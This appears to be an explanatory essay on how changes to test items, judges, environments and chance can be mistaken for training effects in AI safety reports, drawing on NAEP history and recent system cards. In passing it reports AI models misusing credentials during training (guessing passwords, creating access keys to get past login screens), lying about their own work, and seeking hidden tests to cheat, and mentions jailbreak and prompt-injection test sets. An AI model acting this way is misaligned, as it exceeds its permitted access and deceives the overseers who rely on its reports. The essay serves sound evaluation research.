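# Separating the Effects of Training from Changes in the Evaluation in AI Safety Reports

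## What a safety ablation report claims and what can move its numbers

An AI safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something its developer does not want, such as explaining how to make a weapon or deceiving the person it works for. Developers publish results when they release a model, and researchers publish them when they propose a new training method. They often claim that a change in training made a model safer, citing one result from before the change and one from after.

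The second number can be lower for reasons that have nothing to do with training. Between the two measurements, somebody may have rewritten the test questions, switched to a different grader, or fixed a fault in the simulated computer where the test runs. The difference may also be due to chance. The *reported gain* is the difference in a safety score that a report publishes, whatever its cause. The *training effect* is the part of that gain that would appear if only the training had changed. An *evaluation change* is any change in the test items, prompts, grader, simulated computer or scoring code between two measurements.

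### Safety training and ablations

A language model starts as a base model, which learns to continue text by training on an enormous collection of it. Most safety training comes afterwards and shapes what the model will and won't do for a user. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. In adversarial training, developers write attacks meant to draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to refuse them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls the feedback method well established, though human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete. It calls adversarial training imperfect because attackers keep finding new attacks.

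In practice, a developer combines several stages of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes three used at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models: training on machine-written documents that fit the company's written principles for Claude, training on high-quality example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a varied set of practice tasks. When the stages are used together, a better final score gives little indication of which one caused the improvement.

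A *safety ablation* is an experiment that adds or removes one part of a model's training and compares unsafe behaviour with and without it. For example, Kutasov and colleagues used a six-step procedure to produce conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. When they left out the last step, in which Claude rewrites each response to fit the principles better, the model trained on the result misbehaved at a rate of 19% in their tests. When they instead left out the step that polishes the user's side of the conversation, the rate was 2%, which they could not distinguish from the rate for the full procedure. Comparing these rates is a clean way to rank the steps, provided the test stays the same throughout.

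### How a test produces an unsafe rate

A figure such as "19% unsafe" depends on several choices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a general-purpose software framework for building AI tests, splits a test into a dataset of samples, "solvers" that put each sample to the model and collect its output, and scorers that grade the output. A real example is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which measured how small open models behave after fine-tuning, or further training on a modest set of examples.

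The items came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from insults to terrorism to unqualified medical advice. Each item reaches the model inside a prompt, and a developer can change the prompt while keeping the same item by adding standing instructions, changing the template, or rephrasing the request.

The model then answers, partly at random. A language model picks each next piece of text by drawing from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely continuation. Fraser and colleagues ran their tests at zero and at 0.7. When one of their models received the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students twice at 0.7, it scolded the user in one answer and wrote the abuse in the other.

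The next step is to decide which answers are unsafe. When there are hundreds or thousands of answers, this is usually done by a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers. For its judge, SORRY-Bench trained a small model on 2,640 examples labelled by people. The judge's agreement with human annotators was 81% on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Finally, the judge's results are averaged. With n items and k answers to each, the unsafe rate is the number of answers the judge marks as unsafe divided by n × k.

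The judge's rule also determines what counts as "unsafe". SORRY-Bench counts a request as fulfilled if the answer gives substantial help with it. One fine-tuned model, when asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at dinner, produced a vague remark about the economy. The judge marked the request as fulfilled, while a separate toxicity detector scored the remark at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter definition of harm would have lowered the rate without any change to the model. The judge's instructions also affect the rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one model's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of those instructions.

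Agents are models that take actions with software tools. Their test results also depend on the *environment*, which is the simulated computer, tools and files in which an agent is trained or tested. If a file is missing or a tool returns nonsense, the agent may fail to do harm only because it couldn't do anything. Repairing the environment can then raise the unsafe rate without any change in the model.

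### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

If every one of those choices stays fixed and the rate still falls, the result might show that one model behaves better than the other, or that the training method makes models behave better. Reports easily confuse the two claims, which need different evidence.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguished an *artifact*, one particular trained model, from a *procedure*, the recipe that produced it. They studied BERT, an early Google language model whose performance had been reported in thousands of papers, mostly from a small number of released copies. They trained 25 new copies from one recipe, changing only the random starting values and the order of the training data. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the new copies, but it beat all 25 on one task and did worse than they did on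 another. Small differences in the recipe may account for some of that, but a researcher who had compared a rival method with the original copy on either task could easily have published a finding about that copy as a finding about the method.

A claim about a particular model does not require repeating its training. A company choosing between two models only needs to know how those two behave, and giving both the same test, with plenty of items and answers, is enough for that. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compares successive model generations on a *common set* of items given to both models. For Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, the common set holds 812 pairings of a task with an agent program. Over four runs, the newer model showed no compromise on 310 pairings where the older one had been compromised, and the reverse happened on only five. The newer model is clearly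 safer on this set. As the paper notes, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because two generations of a model can differ in many ways.

A claim about a training method is a prediction of what would happen if someone trained again. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) explains why testing one model per method can't support such a claim. Training involves random choices, so each method can produce many different models. A single model from method A may beat a single model from method B by a statistically significant margin and still lose to B's other models. The significance test measures only the uncertainty that comes from the test items. Adding ten thousand prompts would make the comparison of those two models more precise, but it wouldn't show how much scores vary between training runs.

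Which stage of training gets repeated also matters. In machine unlearning, which aims to remove particular data or knowledge from a trained model, researchers commonly train one starting model and then run the unlearning method on it three, five or ten times. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) objects that this samples only one starting model, and proposes training several and running the unlearning several times from each. Sellam and colleagues recommend a paired comparison where the method allows it. The researcher applies the change to each of several starting models and compares each altered model with its unaltered counterpart, so that random variation the two share largely cancels.

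Repeated runs at one setting, however many, support a claim about the method only at that setting. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that runs differing only in their random choices are a small and biased sample of what a method can produce, because settings such as the learning rate (how large a step training takes at each update) also affect the results.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), reports both a controlled comparison and a comparison of two products. It tests a form of safety training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits, instead of teaching it either to comply or to refuse, as older training did. The main test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four answers to each, and a reasoning model as judge. In the controlled comparison, the two models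 differed only in their safety training. The two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, data and general ability, and the paper calls that comparison "not as clean an ablation".

Human reviewers also rated a further sample of answers. In the controlled pair, they considered 87% of answers safe with the old training and 90% with the new. For the two products, the figures were 85% and 90%. The controlled pair supports crediting the new training with at most three of the five percentage points between the products, and Yuan and colleagues describe that three-point difference as a match. The pair also compares only one model with one other, so it is good evidence about the method only if a second training run would give much the same result.

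*Teaching Claude Why* also makes both claims. Most of its experiments are ablations on two smaller or older Claude models. Its discussion says that lessons from these experiments led to most of the updates to safety training data between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that those updates produced "a far safer model". That may well be true, but the claim compares two finished products, and Kutasov and colleagues mention that the training data, practice tasks and rewards also changed in more ordinary ways over the same period.

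### The crossed comparison

The situation is harder when the model and the test both changed. In an invented example, a developer reports that its old model behaved unsafely 22% of the time and its new model 6% of the time, but the developer revised the test in between. Readers cannot tell from the two published numbers how much of the 16-point gain is due to training.

Measuring the new model on the old test and the old model on the new test would help. Running both models on both versions of the test is called a *crossed comparison*. Suppose these two additional measurements are 14% and 12%, respectively.

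| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 22% | 12% |
| New model | 14% | 6% |

There are two routes from the top left of the table to the bottom right. On the route that goes down first, the developer changes the model but keeps the old test, and the rate falls from 22 to 14, so training accounts for 8 points. Switching to the new test then lowers the rate from 14 to 6, so the test change accounts for the other 8.

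Suppose the developer changes the test first and keeps the old model. The rate falls from 22 to 12, so the test accounts for 10 points of the drop. Changing the model then lowers the rate from 12 to 6, so training accounts for the other 6. Changing the model first can divide the drop differently, but the total is still 16 points and both calculations are correct.

They disagree because the effect of training is 8 points on the old test and 6 on the new one. Statisticians call this dependence on the test an *interaction*, and its size here is 22 − 14 − 12 + 6 = 2 points. Training alone removes 8 points and the new test alone removes 10, but together they remove 16 rather than 18. Roughly speaking, two points' worth of failures would have disappeared under either change. That could happen if the revision dropped some badly written scenarios that the old model failed and the new model had learned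 to handle.

*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), which deals with the same problem in comparisons between groups of people, argues that those 2 points belong to neither factor alone. Instant coffee needs both powder and water, and it would be odd to credit the drink to whichever went in last. On that view, the developer should report three numbers: 8 for training, 10 for the test and −2 for the overlap.

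The other common answer is to average the routes. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), a chemistry paper with the same two-by-two layout, does so on the ground that neither order is more correct. In the example, training gets (8 + 6) / 2 = 7 points and the test gets (8 + 10) / 2 = 9. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), written for people who run financial forecasts, handles more than two changes by averaging over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. The work grows quickly, though. If the training, the prompts and the judge all changed, there are six orders to average and eight cells to fill.

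In the example, training lowered the rate by 8 points on the old test and 6 points on the new one. The average is 7 points, which matches neither test. Readers who trust the new test more will want the 6-point figure, while those comparing with last year's results will want the 8-point figure. In relative terms, training cut the rate by about a third on the old test and by half on the new one, so its effect on the new test was smaller in points but larger as a proportion. The four rates, with and without training on each test, are more useful than any single summary of them and take up little room in a report.

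The table also has the problem described in the previous section, because the step from the top row to the bottom row includes every difference between the two models. The 8 and the 6 are training effects if the models differ only in one part of their training, but if the models are two product generations, the numbers reflect all the differences between the products. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), which uses a table of this kind to split the gains of fact-checking systems, includes a similar caveat that the split allocates changes in a score and does not establish what caused a system to reason differently.

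Parts of such tables already exist. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) re-scored GPT-4 on a test of office tasks before and after corrections to the test, and the model's completion rate rose from 49% to 57% without further training. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) paired the prompts from each of five safety tests with the scorer from each, giving 25 combinations, and found that the ranking of fine-tuned models shifted substantially between them. Filling in the whole table for a product is harder, because someone must have kept the old test and still be able to run the old model.

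### Random variation and the two meanings of "seed"

Chance is the third thing that can move the numbers, after training and the test. Suppose each cell of the invented table rests on 440 items with one answer apiece. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, gives about 2 points for the 22% and about 1 point for the 6%. Carried through the arithmetic, the averaged training effect is 7 points give or take 1.6, while the interaction is 2 points give or take 3.2. So the training effect stands well clear of zero and the disagreement between the two routes might be noise. (This treats the four cells as independent. Both models answer the same items, so the true uncertainty is probably a little smaller.)

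That calculation covers only the items and the answers, not the variation between training runs, which can be large. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, the same training set-up produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed.

A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or in the sampling of answers. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Running an experiment with five random seeds means repeating it five times, with different random choices each time, to see how much the result varies.

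Safety reports also use "seed" in an unrelated sense. In Petri, an automated auditing tool that began at Anthropic, a *seed instruction* is a written scenario that an auditing model starts from. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, the auditor takes a paragraph of instructions, invents a user, writes the background prompt, and converses with the model under test for up to 30 turns. A judge then scores the transcript on qualities such as flattery or concerning behaviour.

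Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model on 181 seed instructions, once with each of two auditors. Three judges scored each of the resulting 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per model. The seed instructions are different test items, not random seeds used to repeat the same measurement, so changing them changes what is measured. For that release, Anthropic added 70 seed instructions and revised older ones. It warned that scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios in the mix could bring out the behaviour at all.

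### Three views of what to do

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about where to put their effort. Some would keep the test fixed, with the same items, judge and environment, so that no change in the evaluation can affect the comparison. Others would update the test and re-run earlier models on the new version, because tests become less useful as they age. One way this happens is *saturation*, when recent models all score so near the limit that the test no longer distinguishes between them. A third group favors *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypotheses, measures and analysis with a time stamp before collecting any data, so that nobody can choose a flattering comparison afterwards.

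The fixed-test view corresponds to the left-hand column of the table and the renewal view to the right-hand one, while preregistration means committing in advance to which cells to fill and how to read them. Many researchers combine these approaches. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), for example, sets out a preregistered protocol for improving a tool that looks for software vulnerabilities. Under this protocol, a change to the model's weights is justified only if it beats simpler fixes, such as better prompts, on the same items.

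## The case for keeping the test fixed

Researchers who favor keeping the test fixed argue that nobody can reliably predict which changes to a test will be harmless. The classic evidence comes from American schools in the 1980s.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US government programme that tests a national sample of pupils to track achievement over time. It compares the nine-year-olds of one year with those of another rather than following individual children. A safety report similarly compares a model with its successor.

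NAEP reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds were far lower in 1986 than in 1984. Archie Lapointe, NAEP's executive director, did not believe the drops were real, because if they were, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports his other reasons. The 13-year-olds' reading scores looked normal, as did scores in other subjects, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall elsewhere. NAEP staff looked for a cause in the sampling, the statistics and the types of question, and even considered that some pupils had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys".

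The Education Department then appointed a panel of 15 experts. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that most of them blamed changes in the test. Pupils had taken it 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker readers. Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, thought the decline was real and suspected that a shift away from phonics had harmed low-achieving nine-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. Both sides were arguing from plausibility, because the pupils and the test had changed together and the two effects couldn't be separated using only two sets of scores.

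In 1988, NAEP ran an experiment to separate the effect of changing the test from changes in the pupils. It gave the 1984 reading test to some pupils and the 1986 test to others. Two equivalent groups tested in the same year should read about equally well, so any difference between their scores beyond sampling error comes from the test. Subtracting that difference from the 1986 drop in scores gives an estimate of how much the pupils' reading had changed.

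This is close to the crossed comparison described earlier, but it has no result for the 1986 pupils on the 1984 test. Nobody could give them that test afterward, so the correction has to assume that the new booklets affected them as they did the 1988 pupils. An AI developer who has kept the old model doesn't need that assumption, because the developer can run the old model on either test at any time.

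Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick led the analysis, which appeared as Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, they concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. Most of the apparent drop came from changes in the test. Some decline seems to have been real, which gives Chall a little support, but a rebound within two years fits poorly with a lasting change in how schools taught. The analysts said the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again declined to publish the 1986 scores.

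The test changes also do not seem to have moved every age group's scores in the same direction. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) found a slight improvement among 13-year-olds in the uncorrected data, whereas the later analysis found a slight decline. If both are right, the new booklets raised the 13-year-olds' scores and lowered those of the other two age groups, so subtracting one constant from every score would not have corrected the comparison.

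The case is so useful to the fixed-test view because the changes were small. The assessors had reused questions from 1984, but in a different context. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, attributes much of the trouble to where questions appeared in the booklets and which other questions surrounded them. NAEP's statistical model had treated each question's difficulty as the same wherever it appeared. Zwick (1992) writes that the episode made NAEP much more cautious about changes that seem insubstantial.

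The 1990 report advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *Setting New Standards* (2017) credits the phrase to Beaton and describes it as a guiding rule for NAEP. NAEP has followed the rule by running two tests. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a main test that changes with the curriculum and a separate long-term trend test that reuses the same questions and procedures in each round.

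### The same comparison in a 2026 system card

A system card is the report on a model's testing that a developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers misbehaviour during and after training. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a practice task. Anthropic ran automated classifiers over episodes from the training of Mythos 5.1 and of every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.6.

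One classifier flags credential misuse, which means using or searching for passwords and keys that the model should not have. On a fixed set of environments already used to train the earliest models, it flagged every model in fewer than 0.01% of episodes and never flagged Mythos 5.1. Credential misuse had therefore not risen on the only environments where the models can be compared. Across Mythos 5.1's whole training mix, which included some newer environments, the rate was 0.43%. Comparing that with the earlier models' rate of under 0.01% would make it look as though misuse had risen more than fortyfold.

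The full-mix rate measures how often the behaviour occurred in one model's actual training, about one episode in 230, counting attempts that the model abandoned or corrected by itself. Anyone worried about what the training may have rewarded needs that number. However, it cannot show whether Mythos 5.1 is more inclined to misuse credentials than its predecessors, because the earlier models never trained in the newer environments. The common set allows that comparison, but only for the situations it contains.

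Anthropic gives both kinds of figure for some models on a second behaviour, lying about their own work. A classifier flags episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On the shared environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models, including 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Over each model's full mix, the rate fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5.

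Opus 4.6 looked more honest in the full mix than in the shared environments, while Mythos 5.1 looked worse on credentials in the full mix, so changing the environments can move a rate in either direction. For lying, both comparisons show a drop from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. The drop is about 70% in the shared environments, where the choice of environments cannot explain it. These results do not show that each release improved on the last, since Mythos 5.1 does not have the lowest lying rate among recent models.

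Anthropic used the same judge model for every measurement, which rules out a change of judge as another possible cause of differences in the results. Models often try to cheat by looking for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials, and on shared environments the classifier flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes. Anthropic does not compare attempt rates between models that trained on different environments, because the rates depend heavily on the environments.

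Even in the shared environments, these figures compare products and are not a safety ablation. The episodes also come from training, so each model was learning on the same tasks that supplied its score. A low rate could partly reflect familiarity with those tasks.

### What has to stay the same

The reading anomaly shows that a test can change even when its questions stay the same. For a language model, the equivalent of the booklet is the harness, the code that presents questions to the model and scores its answers. *SafetyRepro*, a study of widely cited alignment tests, lists harness choices that reports often leave unspecified: prompt templates, sampling settings, the number of worked examples in the prompt, scoring rules, and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). These choices can change which of two models looks safer, so the study treats "safer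 than" as a property of a model and a harness together.

Its protocol attaches a commit stamp to each evaluation. A commit is a saved state of a codebase with its own identifier, so anyone can use the stamp to restore the code that produced a result. If two results carry different stamps, a reader at least knows to ask what changed.

Recording the code's version doesn't freeze everything the code calls. The judge, for instance, is often a model that a company serves over the internet and may update or retire. Freezing the judge means recording its exact version, instructions and settings, and saving the transcripts it scored. If the judge later becomes unavailable, the developer can use a single replacement to score both the old and new transcripts. The scores may all change, but they will still be comparable. Saved transcripts help less when the environment or an auditing model has changed,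 because the model under test would have faced different situations.

The items also have to stay secret. Haertel recounts that after NAEP's first mathematics assessment, in 1972–73, NAEP published roughly half the questions to show the public what pupils had been asked. It kept the other half secret and used them again in 1977–78. NAEP never reused a published question, so those questions could no longer help measure trends. By the early 1980s, the shrinking stock of old, secret questions had become a major reason to redesign the whole assessment. AI developers face the same trade-off, because publishing a safety test lets outsiders check it for badly written items, but the test can then end up in training data.

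Some changes to a test are unavoidable, so keeping it fixed requires procedures for handling them. The 1990 report recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. For larger changes, NAEP runs a bridge study, giving the old and new versions at the same time, usually with a smaller sample for the old one. If the results match closely enough, NAEP continues the trend line. If they don't, analysts can estimate the effect of the change and often adjust for it.

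Even the long-term trend test eventually had to be revised. In 2004 NAEP replaced some of its items, many of which dated from the late 1960s, including reading passages about outdated issues. It ran the old version alongside the new one, and the results differed by only a few points. Haertel reports that in the same review the governing board dropped the science trend because its content was seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements.

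### Saturation, leakage and new behaviour

A test that never changes will eventually saturate. The fixed set for credential misuse arguably already has, since every model is below 0.01%. Telling a true rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005% takes about 470,000 episodes from each model by the usual formula (at 5% significance and 80% power). The same system card also tests how well a model can run an influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because its targets were simulated people.

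Defenders of the fixed test can reply that saturation does little to mislead readers. Two models that both score near zero don't create a false impression of progress, and the old items can still reveal a regression if a later model starts failing them. That is true, but a developer can't use a saturated test to detect further improvement. Shepard (2022), in *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations*, makes the corresponding point about schools, where real progress can go undetected if the subject changes and the test does not. She favours small, frequent revisions because she thinks comparisons between neighbouring rounds matter more than comparisons across decades.

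How much a test's ageing matters depends on the comparison. In a safety ablation, a developer can run both models on the test in the same week, so the test has no time to age between the two measurements. If the test is too easy, the developer can pick a harder one and run both models on that. Ageing is mainly a problem for comparisons between product generations, where one of the scores may be a year old.

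Leakage is more dangerous than saturation because it can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If test items or discussions of them enter the training data, the new model may have learned the expected answers without behaving better elsewhere. Kolen describes a mild version of this from NAEP, which Zwick had pointed out. A science question about acid rain appeared unchanged in four assessments between 1978 and 1988, but what it measured shifted. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had become better at science.

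The obvious way to stop a fixed test from leaking into training is to keep it secret and to separate the people who write tests from the data that trains models. Anthropic says that, except where marked, none of the evaluations in its alignment assessment share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training, and that many cover behaviour its training does not directly target. Outsiders largely have to take such a statement on trust. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training directly on cases that resemble the test, which can lower the score even if no item leaks. A fixed test can't reveal leakage or this kind of training by itself. To detect them, somebody has to write fresh items of the same kind and see whether the new model's advantage shrinks on them.

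The hardest objection for advocates of a fixed test to answer is that it contains only situations somebody thought of earlier. In the Mythos 5.1 training run, for example, some practice tasks opened on a login screen and gave the model no valid credentials. These tasks rewarded models for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, creating new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic's staff found this early in the run by reading episodes by hand. Their earlier checks had missed such faults partly because they used older, less capable models, which could not find some of the tricks. A test fixed at that stage would have had the same gap.

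One reply is that a common test set is meant for comparing models, not for discovering new behaviours. On this view, a developer should report both figures, as Anthropic did, and start a new series whenever a new behaviour appears. That seems right, but the new series needs its own baseline. When Anthropic built a separate login-screen test, it also ran its earlier production models on it, and every one of them tried to obtain credentials in 100% of the tasks. The behaviour was therefore not unique to Mythos 5.1, although a comparison using only the old environments would have suggested that almost no Claude model had it.

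## The case for renewing the test and re-running earlier models

OpenAI also regularly runs earlier models on new tests, as Anthropic did with its login screens. When recent models all pass a test, OpenAI writes a harder one and gives it to earlier models too, so that all the models can still be compared on the same test.

### Why OpenAI retired its Standard set

OpenAI used to run a set of prompts called the Standard evaluation to check whether its models would produce hateful content, illicit advice and other forbidden material. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), recent models scored almost perfectly on it, so it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced it with a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, made up of conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, in several languages and with many turns. A judge checks the model's output against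 OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of outputs that are not unsafe.

For the GPT-5 release, OpenAI ran both sets on the new models and on the models they replaced. On the Standard set, gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3 differed slightly on personal data, which OpenAI attributed to noise. On the harder set, gpt-5-main did significantly better than its predecessor GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the failures in that last category low severity.

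Those two regressions weaken one argument for the fixed test, that old items will still detect a model that gets worse. Easy items detect a decline only if the model starts failing easy requests. A model can get worse at handling long, ambiguous conversations and still refuse every blunt request for a bomb recipe.

Saturation is more serious when a developer uses a test to rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic had a suite of AI research tasks for this purpose, since a model that failed them probably lacked the skills to speed up AI research dramatically. Claude Mythos Preview and the models just before it passed nearly all the thresholds, so Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that ability. It kept only the tasks that have no maximum score, for comparing models.

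OpenAI was still using the Production Benchmarks in September 2026. With each release, it publishes new scores for both the new model and earlier ones, and it warns readers not to compare these scores with those in older system cards. It used GPT-5.5 Instant as the baseline for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline for GPT-6 Astra a month later.

The choice of baseline can change the result, because companies keep updating models after release. In November 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the August and October versions of its predecessor. The new model beat the August version in every category, but did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). OpenAI usually runs the latest version of an earlier model. That comparison is useful to users about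 to be switched to the new model, but the baseline may already include safety fixes made after launch.

### Tests built from the old model's failures

The quickest way to make a test hard is to collect conversations that current models handle badly. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks this way, around cases where "our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses" (*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). Many of these cases are long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad answers from past models.

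A test built from prompts that an earlier model failed can favour the next model even if it is no safer. In an invented example, an old model and a new model each give unsafe answers to 10% of 1,000 prompts. The developer keeps the 100 prompts that the old model failed as the new test.

If the failures were random, the old model had the same 10% chance of failing on every prompt. When it is re-run on the 100 prompts it failed, it fails about 10 of them. An equally safe new model also fails about 10, so the comparison is fair. If the failures were stable, the old model fails all 100 again, while an equally safe new model whose failures are unrelated to the old model's fails about 10. The developer would then report that the unsafe rate had fallen from 100% to 10%, even though safety had not improved.

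Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the old model always fails 50 of the 1,000 prompts and fails each of the other 950 about 5% of the time, which adds roughly 50 more failures. On a fresh run of the 100 selected prompts, the old model fails the 50 it always fails and about 3 of the other 50.

| Old model's failures | Old model on fresh run | New model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
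| Random | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Half stable | 53% | 10% | 43 points |
| Stable | 100% | 10% | 90 points |

If p is the old model's chance of failing a given prompt, its expected failure rate when re-run on the selected prompts is the average of p plus the variance of p divided by that average. Re-running the old model removes the part of its bad score that was due to luck, but not the part due to selecting prompts it tends to fail. This bias is smaller if the new model tends to fail the same prompts, as a successor trained on much of the same data often will. There is no bias if both models have the same chance of failing each prompt.

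METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has published data on how consistently a model fails the same tasks. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its failure rate over all the tasks would be 50%. On a test made only of tasks it had failed in a single earlier run, its failure rate in a fresh run would be about 83%. These tasks test ability, and refusals may be less stable, but this evidence suggests that a fresh run would leave much of the selection bias in place.

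OpenAI acknowledges the effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it used attacking models to write a fixed set of jailbreaks. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data. This helps to show that Astra has not merely learned one attacker's style, but the selection problem remains because OpenAI aimed that attacker at earlier models too.

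Anthropic has the same difficulty with a browser test. Professional testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, where 40.0% of attempts succeeded. The company then ran the same attacks on Opus 4.8, where 31.5% succeeded.

Selection does not always distort the result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) measures factual errors on three sets of prompts, including one of conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by earlier models and one representative of factual questions in ordinary ChatGPT use. If selection were inflating the gain, the gain should be larger on the flagged conversations. But GPT-5.6 Sol cut the error rate by roughly 60% on both of these sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut it by roughly 30% on both. The flagged mistakes came from "prior models" in general, so perhaps few of them were GPT-5.5 Instant's own. Still, any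 developer who builds a test from failures could run this check with little effort.

Live traffic is another check. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the old model and others the new one, and nobody picks the conversations for their difficulty. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test of emotional reliance, but did better in an early A/B test, with high statistical confidence. Selecting test conversations because the predecessor had handled them badly would have had the opposite effect, making the new model look better on the difficult test. The two tests measure different things, because the difficult one concentrates on something close to the worst case. Live measurement is also seriously limited by the rarity of bad responses, which gave most of OpenAI's early results wide error bars.

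Developers can avoid selection bias by drawing test items from several models' failures or by choosing them without regard to any model's failures. In the invented example with stable failures, the developer could run both models on all 1,000 prompts and keep every prompt that either one failed. Each model would fail 100 of the about 190 prompts kept, so the two would score the same. If the new model were twice as safe, it would fail half as many as the old one. But the developer can't finalize the items until the new model exists, and the test will be biased against both models when a third is compared with them.

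Anthropic now reports a test that comes closer to this. Its partner Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition to find prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The test keeps 1,130 attacks that worked well across several target models. But Anthropic marks the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model while the attacks were being collected.

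Choosing test items without looking at any model's failures avoids the problem altogether, but it is inefficient. Most ordinary conversations are easy, so a test made from them would start out close to saturation.

### METR's change of test suite

A well-documented example of a renewed test is METR's, which measures ability rather than safety. It estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve for its chance of success against task length, and finds the length where the curve crosses 50%.

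In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, taking the suite from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or revised tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR increased the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, because few of the existing tasks were still too hard for the best models. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

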